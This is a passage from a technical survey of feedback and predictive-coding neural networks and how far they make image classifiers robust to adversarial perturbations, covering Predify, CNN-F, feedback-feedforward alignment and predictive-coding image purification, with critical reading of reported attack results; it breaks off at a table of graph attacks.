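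Choksi and colleagues speculate that the same feedback would make most feedforward architectures more robust, and the *Predify* package is partly meant to let others test this. A user names the blocks in a short configuration file, and the package generates the code for the network with feedback. Its default feedforward and feedback coefficients, both 0.3, give the predictions considerably more influence than the coefficients used for the published attack results. The package leaves users to choose how many blocks to use, where to divide the network and which coefficients to set, and the paper describes no established method for making these choices.

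All the classifiers in these studies are convolutional. The update rule requires only a block, its input and a decoder that reconstructs that input, so in principle it could also be applied to the layers of a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate all parts of an image to one another. The experiments don't show whether it would help there. Alamia and colleagues mention transformers for a different reason, suggesting that an attention mechanism could set the coefficients from the image itself, so that a noisy picture receives more feedback than a clean one.

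Sagar (2025), in *DMPCN*, argues that predictive-coding networks usually correct errors either locally or across the whole image, and adapt poorly to inputs of varying complexity. His network combines local and global error feedback and adjusts it to the complexity of the input. He reports faster convergence and higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of small greyscale images. These gains are in ordinary classification and don't establish whether adaptive feedback also resists attacks. An attacker might be able to exploit the adaptation by making an image look simple.

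Some predictive-coding networks gain nothing from extra iterations at test time. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses predictive coding to adapt an already trained classifier to new data. In such a network, when the input is fixed and the output is free, a single forward pass gives the same activity as the full iterative procedure. The predictions run from the input towards the output, so after the forward pass every layer already equals its prediction and there is no error left to correct. Predify's iterations change the answer only because its decoders run in the opposite direction and reconstruct imperfectly, which leaves an error at every block even for a clean image.

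The reverse experiment is to train a network to predict and then run it as a plain forward pass, which also separates the predictive objective from the iterative dynamics. *Predify* does not do this, but *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) does. In its ablations, a standard ResNet-50 trained with X-PhiNet, a self-supervised method that learns by prediction, had a robust accuracy of 0.31% under a version of AutoAttack. AKOrN, an encoder whose units behave as coupled oscillators, reached 64.98% without predictive training and 76.63% with it.

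Within that family of models, learning to predict gave almost no protection on its own and added about 12 points to an encoder that was already robust. The encoder lacks the generative feedback that *Predify* adds, so the result can't be used to judge the gains from feedback. It is evidence against the idea that a predictive training objective is enough to make an ordinary classifier robust. The oscillatory encoder's high figures depend on whether the attack had useful gradients to follow, so they need the same scrutiny as those for any defence that computes its answer over several steps.

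## Generative feedback from the predicted class

Each decoder in Predify reconstructs only the block directly below it. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020) presented CNN-F, short for "convolutional neural network with feedback", which starts its feedback from the class scores. CNN-F computes these scores for an image, generates the features they imply, moves its own features towards the generated ones, and classifies again. Predify's classifier stays frozen, but Huang and colleagues trained the whole network with the feedback running, so training can reward the network for classifying well after feedback.

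### A generative model made of the classifier's own weights

The feedback path is a deconvolutional generative model (DGM), which Nguyen and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It describes how an image could arise from a label, working from the top layer down. Suppose that the classifier has $L$ layers with weights $W(\ell)$ and biases $b(\ell)$. The model generates features as follows:

1. It draws a class label $y$, with every class equally likely.
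2. It computes the top-level activity $g(L-1) = W(L)^{T} y$, which is the set of final-layer weights that belongs to that class.
3. At each layer it draws a binary switch $z$ for every unit. The switch is on with probability $e^{bg}/(e^{bg}+1)$, where $b$ and $g$ are the bias and the generated activity at that unit.
4. It computes the activity one layer down, $g(\ell-1) = W(\ell)^{T}\,(z(\ell)\odot g(\ell))$. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W(\ell)^{T}$ runs the layer's filters in reverse.
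5. At a chosen layer $k$ it stops and draws the features $h$ from a Gaussian distribution centred on $g(k)$, with standard deviation $\sigma$.

If $k$ is 0, the model generates pixels. Otherwise the first $k$ layers of the classifier turn the image into features, and the feedback reconstructs those features.

The model uses switches because a label holds far less information than an image, and the classifier discards information as it processes the image. The classifier's ReLU functions replace negative values with zero, so a switch at a ReLU layer records whether a unit was active. Its max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region and lose its position, so a switch at a pooling layer records where that value was. With the label and the switches, the model can generate the particular shoe in the image and not just an average one.

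The feedback reuses the forward filters in reverse and has no weights of its own, so each filter must both recognise a pattern and generate it.

### Three estimates that have to agree

Huang and colleagues call a label, a set of switches and a set of features self-consistent if each is the most probable value given the other two:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y p(y\mid\hat{h},\hat{z}), \qquad \hat{h} = \arg\max_h p(h\mid\hat{y},\hat{z}), \qquad \hat{z} = \arg\max_z p(z\mid\hat{h},\hat{y})$$

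Statisticians call such a value a maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. The features are the easiest of the three. A Gaussian is most probable at its centre, so $\hat{h}$ is simply the generated activity $g(k)$. A ReLU switch is on when the activity coming up, $f$, and the activity coming down, $g$, have the same sign. For the label, the network runs a forward pass with two modified operations. With $c = 1$ where the feedback $g$ is zero or positive, and $c = -1$ where it is negative, they are:

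$$\text{AdaReLU}(f) = \max(c f,\, 0), \qquad \text{AdaPool}(f) = c \cdot \text{MaxPool}(c f)$$

Where the feedback is positive, AdaReLU and AdaPool act as ordinary ReLU and max-pooling. Where it is negative, AdaReLU passes on a unit only if its activity is also negative, and AdaPool picks the smallest value in the region instead of the largest. The feedback therefore serves as a target and also gates the next forward pass, dropping units whose activity has the opposite sign.

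The printed AdaReLU formula does not quite match the proof behind it. In the proof, the next layer receives $z \odot f$, which keeps a negative activity negative, but the printed formula makes it positive. AdaPool restores the sign by multiplying by $c$ a second time, a step AdaReLU seems to lack.

Three estimates can agree with each other and still be wrong about the image, so Huang and colleagues also require the generated features $\hat{h}$ to match the features $h$ computed from the image. They expect clean, familiar images to meet all the conditions after one forward pass, so that only difficult images need feedback. However, the algorithm doesn't check whether an image meets the conditions, and it runs a preset number of iterations on every image.

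### One image through the network

The first $k$ layers encode the image once as features $h_0$. An ordinary forward pass, with standard ReLU and max-pooling, gives the first class scores and the first set of switches. The feedback then starts from the scores of all the classes, not from the winning class alone, which keeps some of the network's uncertainty. It generates activity for every layer down to $k$, and the network moves its features part of the way towards the result:

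$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(g(k) - h)$$

The next forward pass starts from the new $h$, uses AdaReLU and AdaPool, and moves each layer's activity towards its generated counterpart by the same rule. It produces new class scores, which start the next round of feedback. A step size $\eta$ of 1 would replace the old features with the generated ones. Huang and colleagues found that smaller steps made training easier and gave better robustness, and they used 0.1 in their adversarial-training experiments.

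Predify feeds the image into the lowest block again at every iteration. CNN-F never goes back to the image after encoding it, so the original features slowly fade. With $\eta = 0.1$, they have a weight of 0.9 after one iteration and 0.81 after two, the number of iterations Huang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The remaining 0.19 is activity that the network generated from its scores for the same perturbed image.

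A toy network illustrates the danger in this loop. It has two features, a layer that copies them into two units, and two classes. The score of class A is half of unit 1 minus half of unit 2, and the score of class B is the negative of that. A clean image has features 0.5 and 0.6, so the network correctly predicts B, with a score of 0.05 against −0.05 for A. An attacker changes the features to 0.6 and 0.5, which swaps the two scores, so the network predicts A.

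The reversed weights turn the scores 0.05 and −0.05 into generated activity of 0.05 for unit 1 and −0.05 for unit 2. With a step of 0.1, the features move to 0.545 and 0.445. This example leaves out the matching update inside the layer. Unit 2, which carries the evidence for B, has positive activity and negative feedback, so AdaReLU sets it to zero. The score of A rises to 0.27 and that of B falls to −0.27. Feedback has increased the lead of A, the wrong class, from 0.10 to about 0.55. On the clean image, it would have increased B's lead in the same way.

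A real network has many layers and classes, so the runner-up classes and the switches can preserve evidence that the toy network discards, depending on the weights learned in training. An early design with class-driven feedback had this problem on simple images. *Attentional Neural Network* (2014) showed that top-down connections were essential for cleaning up noisy digits, but that one pass was enough and iteration seemed "only to confirm the initial bias". Iteration did help on a harder, more cluttered version of the task.

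### What the training rewards

CNN-F trains with three losses, which Huang and colleagues compute at every iteration:

- a cross-entropy loss, the usual classification loss, on the class scores;
- a reconstruction loss, the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ between the image's features and the generated ones;
- an intermediate reconstruction loss, the squared distance at higher layers between the activity of the first forward pass and the generated activity, which keeps gradients stable when training runs through several iterations.

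In the published runs, the reconstruction losses had a weight of 0.1 and the main classification loss had a weight of 1.0, so CNN-F's feedback learns both to reconstruct and to classify. Alamia and colleagues found an advantage for feedback trained only to reconstruct. That advantage may not apply to CNN-F, because its feedback cannot move away from reconstruction without also changing the forward filters.

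### What the theorem proves

The main theoretical result links the generative model to the classifier. Under three assumptions, the probability $p(y \mid h, z)$ that the DGM assigns to a label, given the features and the switches, has the same parametric form as a CNN with AdaReLU and AdaPool. The assumptions hold certain quantities constant:

- The squared length of the generated features, $\lVert g(k) \rVert^2$, is the same whatever the class.
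- Every class is equally likely in advance.
- The factor that normalises the distribution of the switches, $\sum_z e^{s(y,z)}$, is the same for every class. Here $s(y,z)$ is the sum over all layers of the inner product of the biases with $z \odot g$.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. Up to terms that don't depend on the class,

$$\log p(y\mid h,z) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert h - g(k)\rVert^2 + s(y,z) - \log\sum_z e^{s(y,z)} + \log p(y)$$

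The second and third assumptions remove the last two terms. Expanding the square gives a term in $\lVert h \rVert^2$, which is the same for every class, a term in $\lVert g(k) \rVert^2$, which the first assumption removes, and the inner product of $g(k)$ and $h$. This leaves the inner product divided by $\sigma^2$, plus $s(y,z)$.

This remainder is the CNN's own score for class $y$, multiplied by a constant. The generated features are the label's weights passed down through reversed filters, and in an inner product a reversed filter on one side equals the ordinary filter on the other: $\langle W^T a, h\rangle = \langle a, Wh\rangle$. Moving the filters across one layer at a time, and absorbing one bias term of $s(y,z)$ at each step, turns the downward pass on the label into an upward pass on the features. At the end, the published proof in effect sets $\sigma$ to 1 and drops the constant,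 which would change the network's confidence but not the ranking of the classes.

Huang and colleagues compare the relationship between the DGM and the CNN to that between Gaussian naive Bayes and logistic regression. Gaussian naive Bayes models how each class produces data, while logistic regression models the label directly, but both lead to the same formula for the label's probability. The same is true of the DGM and the CNN, so the theorem justifies using the forward pass as the label step in the search for self-consistency. Without the theorem, this choice of label step would be a heuristic.

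The theorem gives no bound on robustness, because it holds for any weights that meet its assumptions, including those of a network that a tiny perturbation fools. It takes $h$ and $z$ as given, but an attacker controls both through the image. It also doesn't show that alternating between the three estimates converges, or that it finds the most probable combination. As an approximation, the network estimates all the switches at once, layer by layer, and then takes a small step instead of the full one.

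The assumptions hold only in part. Balanced datasets satisfy the assumption that classes are equally likely. To address the assumption of constant length, Huang and colleagues divide the activity at each layer by its length and prove a second version of the theorem for networks that do this. This version requires upward and downward activity to have equal lengths. Their training does not enforce the assumption about the switches.

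### Training on clean images only

The first experiment used a small network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Huang and colleagues trained a plain CNN and a CNN-F on clean images for 30 passes through the data, with pixel-level reconstruction. They attacked both networks with FGSM and 40-step PGD, and plotted the results for attacks on the output before feedback, which did more damage than end-to-end attacks.

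CNN-F kept more of its accuracy than the CNN under both attacks, and its advantage was larger at larger attack budgets. CNN-F networks trained with more iterations did better. Since neither the CNN nor CNN-F was trained on adversarial images, the gain must come from the feedback design and its reconstruction loss. Choksi and colleagues offered the same kind of evidence for Predify, but CNN-F was tested with a much smaller network and an easier dataset.

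They also tried to show why the feedback works. They plotted the direction in which it moved each point on a two-dimensional slice through the space of images around one validation image. The arrows crossed the boundaries between classes and pointed back towards the original image. This agrees with the idea of a pull towards clean data, but an attacker can move in all 784 dimensions of a Fashion-MNIST image, and the slice covers only two, chosen for the variation they capture and not for their vulnerability to attack. The paper also includes blurred and noisy images of clothing that the feedback visibly restored, which show its effect on corruptions that people can see.

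### Combining feedback with adversarial training

The main results come from adversarially trained networks. For Fashion-MNIST, Huang and colleagues used a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and ran one inference iteration. For CIFAR-10, they used WideResNet-40-2, which has 40 layers and twice the usual number of channels, and ran two iterations. Training used seven-step PGD attacks on the output before feedback.

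The two architectures were trained with different losses. The plain CNN had standard adversarial training. CNN-F was trained on a classification loss for both adversarial and clean images, with a small weight on the clean ones, and on a reconstruction loss. The reconstruction loss had a new target, which required the features generated from an adversarial image to match the features of its clean original. This made the pull back to clean activity, the core of the defence hypothesis, an explicit training goal.

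Huang and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD, with SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the network's outputs on randomly perturbed copies of the image, and with a transfer attack that used adversarial images made on the plain CNN. They report each network's lowest accuracy across all attacks, averaged over three training runs. They took CNN-F's answer either from the last iteration or from the average of the scores over all iterations.

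| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy over the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CNN | 89.97% | 77.09% |
| | CNN-F, last iteration | 89.87% | 78.34% |
| | CNN-F, average | 89.77% | 79.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CNN | 79.09% | 42.31% |
| | CNN-F, last iteration | 78.68% | 48.90% |
| | CNN-F, average | 80.27% | 48.72% |

CNN-F's best adversarial accuracy is 2.5 points above the baseline on Fashion-MNIST (79.55% against 77.09%) and 6.6 points above it on CIFAR-10 (48.90% against 42.31%). The Fashion-MNIST figure uses the average over iterations, while the CIFAR-10 figure uses the last iteration. With the last iteration on both datasets, the Fashion-MNIST gain is 1.3 points, and with the average on both, the CIFAR-10 gain is 6.4 points. The gains are larger than the variation between runs, and there is almost no loss of clean accuracy.

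Both networks had adversarial training, so the architecture can account for at most the difference between them, not the full 48.90%. Part of that difference may come from the loss that matches adversarial features to clean ones, which could also help an ordinary network without feedback. Huang and colleagues did not report a plain CNN trained with such a loss.

The size of the CIFAR-10 gain also depends on two settings varied in the experiments: the depth to which the feedback reconstructs, counted in basic blocks from the start of the network, and the weight of the classification loss on clean images.

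| Network (answer from the last iteration) | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy over the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 79.09% | 42.31% |
| CNN-F, block 3, clean weight 0.05 | 78.94% | 46.03% |
| CNN-F, block 4, clean weight 0.05 | 78.69% | 47.97% |
| CNN-F, block 5, clean weight 0.05 | 78.68% | 48.90% |
| CNN-F, block 5, clean weight 0.1 | 78.19% | 47.65% |
| CNN-F, block 5, clean weight 0.5 | 82.14% | 45.98% |

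Every variant beat the CNN, and the one with a clean weight of 0.5 was also three points more accurate on clean images. The headline result comes from the best of the five networks, so its 6.6-point margin is probably somewhat high, and 3.7 to 6.6 points is a fairer range. Reconstructing to a deeper layer helped. In Predify, too, the gain did not seem to come mainly from cleaner pixels.

It is unclear how much of the 48.90% accuracy would survive a stronger attack. That figure comes from PGD on the output before feedback, and the end-to-end version of the attack left slightly more accuracy, which is a warning sign that the gradients may be unreliable. SPSA was meant to catch that problem but was too weak to be a dependable check. It left the plain CNN at 66.61%, while ordinary PGD had brought it down to 42.31%. Huang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which is a harder test. *Neither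 Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes it as a combination of two versions of PGD, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack. The two PGD versions use different losses and need no hand-set step size, and Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients.

CNN-F was also compared with a modest baseline. The wider feedforward network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, close to CNN-F's robustness, and had much better clean accuracy, although the details of the attacks differ.

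### A return path with its own weights

CNN-F's reversed filters are a problem for modelling the brain, because neuroscientists know of no mechanism that would keep separate forward and feedback synapses equal. Backpropagation has the same problem, called the weight transport problem, because it also sends error signals down through the forward weights in reverse. Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if its errors travel down through fixed random weights, a method known as feedback alignment.

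*Brain-like Flexible Visual Inference by Harnessing Feedback-Feedforward Alignment* (Toosi and Issa, NeurIPS 2023) presents a method called FFA. The forward path learns to classify, and a separate feedback path learns to reconstruct the image from the ten class outputs alone. Each path carries the errors that train the other.

For a network with one hidden layer, the forward path computes $h_f = W_{f1}X$ and then $Y = W_{f2}h_f$. The classification error $e_f$ is the target minus $Y$. Updating $W_{f1}$ requires an error for the hidden layer. Backpropagation would use $W_{f2}^{T}e_f$, and feedback alignment would use a random matrix times $e_f$. FFA uses $W_{b2}e_f$, where $W_{b2}$ is the first layer of the decoder. The decoder then reconstructs the image as $\hat{X} = W_{b1}W_{b2}Y$, and FFA updates $W_{b2}$ by passing the reconstruction error through the forward weight $W_{f1}$. The forward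 and decoder paths roughly align during training, although no loss term enforces this.

On MNIST, the convolutional version reconstructed digits as well as an autoencoder trained by backpropagation and classified them slightly less accurately than a classifier trained by backpropagation. It did clearly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10, and Toosi and Issa used only MNIST for the rest of their experiments.

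Toosi and Issa report that FFA networks resist both Gaussian noise and adversarial attack better than networks trained by backpropagation. They used FGSM attacks on MNIST, with perturbation budgets from 0 to 1. They computed the true gradient for the backpropagation network, but for the FFA network they sent the error down through the learned feedback weights, which gives only an approximate gradient. An attacker who knows the weights has no reason to use this approximation, because ordinary backpropagation through the forward path gives the exact gradient however the network was trained.

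Earlier results for feedback alignment show that such a test can be very misleading. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, Akrout (2019) attacked small networks on MNIST with FGSM and two iterative attacks, propagating the errors back through each network's own feedback weights. The networks trained with random feedback stayed at about 97% accuracy for every perturbation budget up to 1, while the backpropagation networks fell to 0%.

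With pixel values between 0 and 1, that result can't reflect real robustness. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, and a budget of 1 lets him replace any digit with any other. No classifier can keep 97% accuracy against a competent attack with budgets that large, so the attack must have failed. Akrout's transfer test also suggests this, since adversarial images made on a backpropagation network did fool the random-feedback network. He had also cited measurements from larger networks showing that, for most layers, the angle between feedback-alignment updates and the true ones was more than 80 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean the two were unrelated.

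FFA's feedback weights align with its forward weights, so the gradients they give the attacker are presumably better than random. They are still not the true gradients, and the published curves don't show how much accuracy would remain under an attack that used the true ones. The attack test also ran the classifier as a single forward pass. The feedback path shaped the weights during training but corrected nothing at test time, so even with the true gradients, the experiment would test a learning rule and not generative feedback.

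*Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (2025) studies related learning rules whose feedback weights match the forward weights in sign but not in size. This feedback only carries learning signals and does not learn to reconstruct or classify. The paper reports better resistance to gradient-based attacks, with accuracy close to backpropagation's. It also tests black-box attacks, which don't use the weights, to isolate the effect on attacks that do. If the gain appeared only against attacks that use the weights, it would suggest that the gradients had become less useful to attackers more than that the classifier had become more robust.

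In other experiments, Toosi and Issa did run the feedback at test time, by passing the reconstruction back in as the next input. On noisy digits, the FFA network held its accuracy over four rounds but did not recover the accuracy lost to noise, whereas the networks trained by backpropagation or random feedback drifted. When they started the loop from pure noise and added more noise at each round, it eventually settled on clear digits, and adding the average activity of a class steered it to a "5" or a "3". The feedback path is therefore generative, which is also a reason for caution about using it as a defence, because the loop can turn an attacked image into a convincing wrong digit.

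### Newer designs and what their feedback learns

Several designs since 2024 pair a classifier with a generative component or feed its output back to its input. They differ in what the feedback is trained to do.

Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, train feedback purely to classify. Their network keeps a two-part state, using one part to compute the class scores and joining the other to the input image for the next round. They train the whole network with a cross-entropy loss on the answer after five rounds, with no reconstruction term. To keep the loop stable, they shrink each successive update by a factor of $e$. If the updates are otherwise of similar size, the first one, which runs before there is any real feedback, makes up about 64% of the total.

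Calhas and Oliveira tested the design with Gaussian noise, which they also added during training, and with small training sets. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the feedback network reached 41.83% accuracy without noise, against 36.31% for the feedforward network, and 27.80% against 26.04% at the highest noise level. They interpret this as stronger robustness, but the feedback network lost 14 points to noise and the feedforward network lost 10, so the feedback network's advantage is mostly in general accuracy and shrinks with noise. Neither test measures robustness to adversarial examples.

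*Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (2026) describes feedback that only reconstructs images. The network stores images as compact patterns and retrieves them iteratively from damaged versions. The paper claims better reconstructions under noise, brightness changes and adversarial perturbation. Good retrieval does not guarantee correct classification, because the stored pattern closest to an attacked image may belong to the wrong class.

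*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) combines both aims and most closely resembles CNN-F. It places a generative classifier on top of a pretrained CNN such as VGG or ResNet. The classifier is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few random variables and learns to regenerate the input from them. It regenerates both the image and the CNN's features, and predicts the class by Bayesian inference. The pretrained CNN provides the accuracy, and the paper attributes the robustness to the generative part. Unlike CNN-F, it uses the regenerated signals to evaluate the classes and does not feed them back into the lower layers.

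A generative classifier judges classes in this way. It picks the class for which $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ is highest, where $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of the whole image given the class and $p(y)$ is the prior probability of the class. CNN-F only approximates this, because it conditions on one estimated set of switches instead of considering all the ways a class could have produced the image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) builds generative classifiers from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They did better than ordinary classifiers when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images, and were also more accurate on most datasets without such a shift. The proposed explanation is that a model of the entire input can't rely on a few convenient features. Adversarial perturbations may well exploit such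 features, but doing better under natural shifts doesn't establish robustness to perturbations chosen to make the model fail.

*Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) brings back the alternation between image and label that CNN-F introduced, with far stronger generators. One diffusion model refines the image and another refines the class scores, each guiding the other, while the classifier stays unchanged. The generators are trained to model data, and the class scores steer them only at test time. The method improved accuracy under a range of corruptions in both image classification and speech recognition, and in most settings it outperformed cleaning the input before classifying it. A corrupted image usually produces vague class scores at first, and the cleaner image can sharpen them. An attacked image often produces confident scores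 for the wrong class, and those scores would then guide the refinement of the image.

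## Networks trained by predictive coding, and their use to clean perturbed images

Unlike Predify and CNN-F, some networks also learn their weights from local prediction errors. For each training image, the activities settle before the weights change. These networks could therefore be robust because their weights differ from those backpropagation would find, or because the settling process can run again at test time, on the hidden activities or on the image itself.

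### How the weights learn

Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, describe the usual version for classifiers. The layers hold activities from $h_0$, the image, to $h_L$, the label. Each layer predicts the next one, $\mu_l = f(h_{l-1}, W_{l-1})$, and the energy is half the sum of the squared errors $e_l = h_l - \mu_l$. Training on one image works like this:

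1. The trainer clamps both ends, which means holding $h_0$ at the image and $h_L$ at the correct label so that neither can change.
2. The layers in between get starting values, usually from an ordinary forward pass.
3. The network runs $T$ inference iterations. Each one moves every hidden layer down the gradient of the energy:
$$\Delta h_l = \alpha\left(-e_l + \left(\frac{\partial \mu_{l+1}}{\partial h_l}\right)^{T} e_{l+1}\right)$$
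4. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from.

This is the same kind of descent as in Rao and Ballard's model, but the predictions run towards the label instead of the image.

In a chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output, suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 1, and the correct output is 1. The forward pass sets the hidden unit to 0.5, which predicts an output of 0.5. The whole error, 0.5, is at the output, and the energy is 0.125. With a step size of 0.25, the hidden unit moves to 0.625, then to 0.6875, and approaches 0.75. At 0.75, the hidden unit and the output each have an error of 0.25, and the energy has halved to 0.0625. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight now rises by 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025 and the second by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.019. The next forward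 pass on this input gives 0.535 instead of 0.5. Backpropagation at the same learning rate would have raised the weights by 0.05 and 0.025.

Before the network settled, the error at the hidden unit was zero, so the first weight would not have changed. Each iteration carries the error back one layer from the label, so a network with $L$ layers of weights needs at least $L$ iterations. Stenlund notes that, after settling, a weight update needs only information available at the two ends of the connection.

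### Clamped and unclamped values at test time

When the trained network classifies a new image, the label is unknown, so the output is left unclamped, free to take any value. As in the fine-tuned classifiers described earlier, the forward pass leaves no error for further iterations to correct. Pinchetti and colleagues note that this holds for every network whose predictions run from the image to the label without loops. Such a network settles hundreds of thousands of times during training but classifies with a single forward pass. An attacker can therefore use ordinary PGD without differentiating through iterations, and any extra robustness must come from the weights.

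Networks in which each layer predicts the one below it do need iterations. In the basic algorithm that Stenlund presents, these predictions run down to the pixels. The hidden activities start as small random numbers, so they represent the image only after settling through repeated updates. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (2022) notes that iterative inference in general runs a separate optimisation for each input, which takes several iterations to converge. In its hybrid design, a second network running from the pixels upwards supplies better starting values, which settling then refines.

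The image can also be unclamped, so that it becomes another layer of activity and its pixels move towards what the layer above predicts. In the one-pixel network used earlier, the unit predicts a pixel of twice its own activity, and a higher layer predicts the unit's activity. Suppose the clean pixel is 1.0, the attacker has raised it to 1.1, and the higher layer predicts 0.5 for the unit. With the pixel clamped at 1.1, the unit settles at 0.54. With the pixel unclamped, both prediction errors can reach zero, so the unit settles at 0.5 and the pixel returns to 1.0, which removes the perturbation.

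However, the result depends entirely on the prediction from above. If the attack has pushed that prediction to 0.6, the unclamped pixel ends at 1.2, further from the clean value than the attacker had moved it. An unclamped pixel is also not held to its starting value, so the network would turn a clean pixel of 0.9 into 1.0. Unclamping can therefore remove real detail as completely as it can remove a perturbation.

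### Rewriting an image before a separate classifier sees it

In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) use a predictive-coding network to clean attacked images. The network settles with the image clamped, then settles again with it unclamped, so that the image can change. An ordinary classifier, trained separately by backpropagation, then labels the result. This is a form of purification, which other defences carry out with much stronger generative models. The two networks share only the dataset, so the cleaning network needs no information about the classifier's architecture, whereas Predify has to be built into the classifier.

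The cleaning network for MNIST had fully connected layers of 784, 128, 64, 32, 16 and 10 units, and Ganjidoost and Orchard trained it on 6,000 images, a tenth of the training set. Training took about six hours, against five minutes for the classifiers. Its own accuracy was low:

| Network | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive-coding network | 74.22% | 22.59% |
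| Fully connected classifier | 92.82% | 52.04% |
| Convolutional classifier | 96.50% | 72.52% |

Guessing would give 10% on either dataset, so the CIFAR-10 network had learned little about what its images show.

Ganjidoost and Orchard sampled separately from the images that the predictive-coding network classified correctly and those it got wrong. They then attacked the two classifiers, mainly with the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, with no fixed limit on its size. With C&W, they targeted all nine wrong labels for each image. They also ran FGSM, BIM and PGD as untargeted attacks with a fixed limit on perturbation size. For the main results, they kept only the C&W images that had fooled the classifier, so its accuracy on them started at 0%.

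| Images, by the predictive-coding network's answer before the attack | Classifier attacked | Predictive-coding network correct on the attacked image | Classifier correct on the rewritten image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, correct | Fully connected | 70% | 81% |
| MNIST, correct | Convolutional | 68% | 84% |
| MNIST, wrong | Fully connected | 9% | 44% |
| MNIST, wrong | Convolutional | 4% | 57% |
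| CIFAR-10, correct | Fully connected | 79% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, correct | Convolutional | 85% | 83% |

The abstract reports improvements of about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10. These are averages over the two classifiers for images that the predictive-coding network had already classified correctly. On MNIST, combining the correctly and incorrectly classified images, weighted by group size and by how often the attack succeeded, gives about 70% for the fully connected classifier and 76% for the convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, the network classifies only 22.59% of images correctly, and it appears to classify 79% to 85% of attacked images correctly only because the test began with images it already got right.

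The CIFAR-10 samples raise a further doubt because the convolutional classifier did better on them than on clean test images. Of the attacked images that the predictive-coding network initially misclassified, the classifier labelled 92% correctly after rewriting, but its accuracy on clean test images is only 72.52%. Cleaning an attacked image should not make it easier to classify than an unattacked one. These images were probably unusually easy for the classifier, perhaps because they came from its training set, on which its accuracy is 98.48%.

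The effect was much weaker against the other attacks. Averaged over FGSM, BIM and PGD, the fully connected classifier's error rate on MNIST fell from 29.88% to 12.25% after rewriting in the favourable group. The convolutional classifier's error rate on images from the other group stayed at 37%. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers got more than half of the rewritten images wrong in every case. Ganjidoost and Orchard give the attack budget as ε = 0.75 without a scale. Since they write another budget as 0.78%, it is probably 0.75% of the pixel range, or about 2/255. They list the method's ineffectiveness against these attacks as an open problem.

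They suggest that an untargeted attack is free to cross the decision boundaries of both networks at once, while a targeted attack goes after one particular boundary. A simpler explanation is that the C&W attack keeps the perturbation as small as it can, so the image lies just past the classifier's decision boundary, and a slight change in almost any direction may bring it back. A standard Gaussian blur also restored many of the labels, though in most cases fewer than the predictive-coding network did. PGD, by contrast, uses its whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, and its images usually end up deeper in the wrong region.

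### What the attacker did not know

All of these attacks used the gradients of the classifier alone. The attacker knew every weight of the classifier but did not know that a cleaning network would alter the image first. The defended system applies the classifier to the cleaning network's output, so it is a different function of the image. The 81% and 84% therefore measure how often perturbations designed for the classifier alone fail against the combined system, as in a transfer attack.

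Ganjidoost and Orchard explain their method using an energy landscape with several low points, one for each kind of image the network has learned. An attacked image that is still in the region around its original low point moves back down to it. An image that has crossed into a neighbouring region moves down to the wrong low point, and rewriting it makes the error worse. On this account, an attacker would look for an image that the classifier will misread after it has moved to the low point of the wrong region.

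Such images are not rare. Among MNIST images that the cleaning network had classified correctly, 15.42% of all C&W attempts on the fully connected classifier and 11.60% of those on the convolutional classifier still succeeded after the rewriting, although the attack was not designed to survive it. The cleaning network also misclassifies about a quarter of unperturbed MNIST test images. An attacker who included the cleaning network in the search would start from those cases. In principle, the attacker could compute gradients through the settling process, because its updates are smooth.

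A deployed system would also have to rewrite every image, because it cannot tell which ones an attacker has changed. The main results cover only attacked images, so they do not show how much accuracy the classifiers would lose on clean ones. Ganjidoost and Orchard found that rewriting made the classifier mislabel some attacked images it had labelled correctly, but it corrected more errors than it introduced.

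### A test on graphs

Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding*, tested whether training by predictive coding alone makes a network more robust. They worked with graphs in which, for example, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and the task is to label each paper with its subject. A graph convolutional network does this by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The researchers trained such networks by predictive coding and compared them with the same architecture trained by backpropagation. Predictions run from input to output, so by the argument above, the settled state for a new graph is the forward pass, and the two kinds of network differ only in their weights.

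On clean graphs the two were about equally accurate. Byiringiro and colleagues expected the difference to appear under attack, because predictive coding distributes the errors through the network before any weight changes. They ran several attacks, each with its own budget and assumptions:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Budget | Access |
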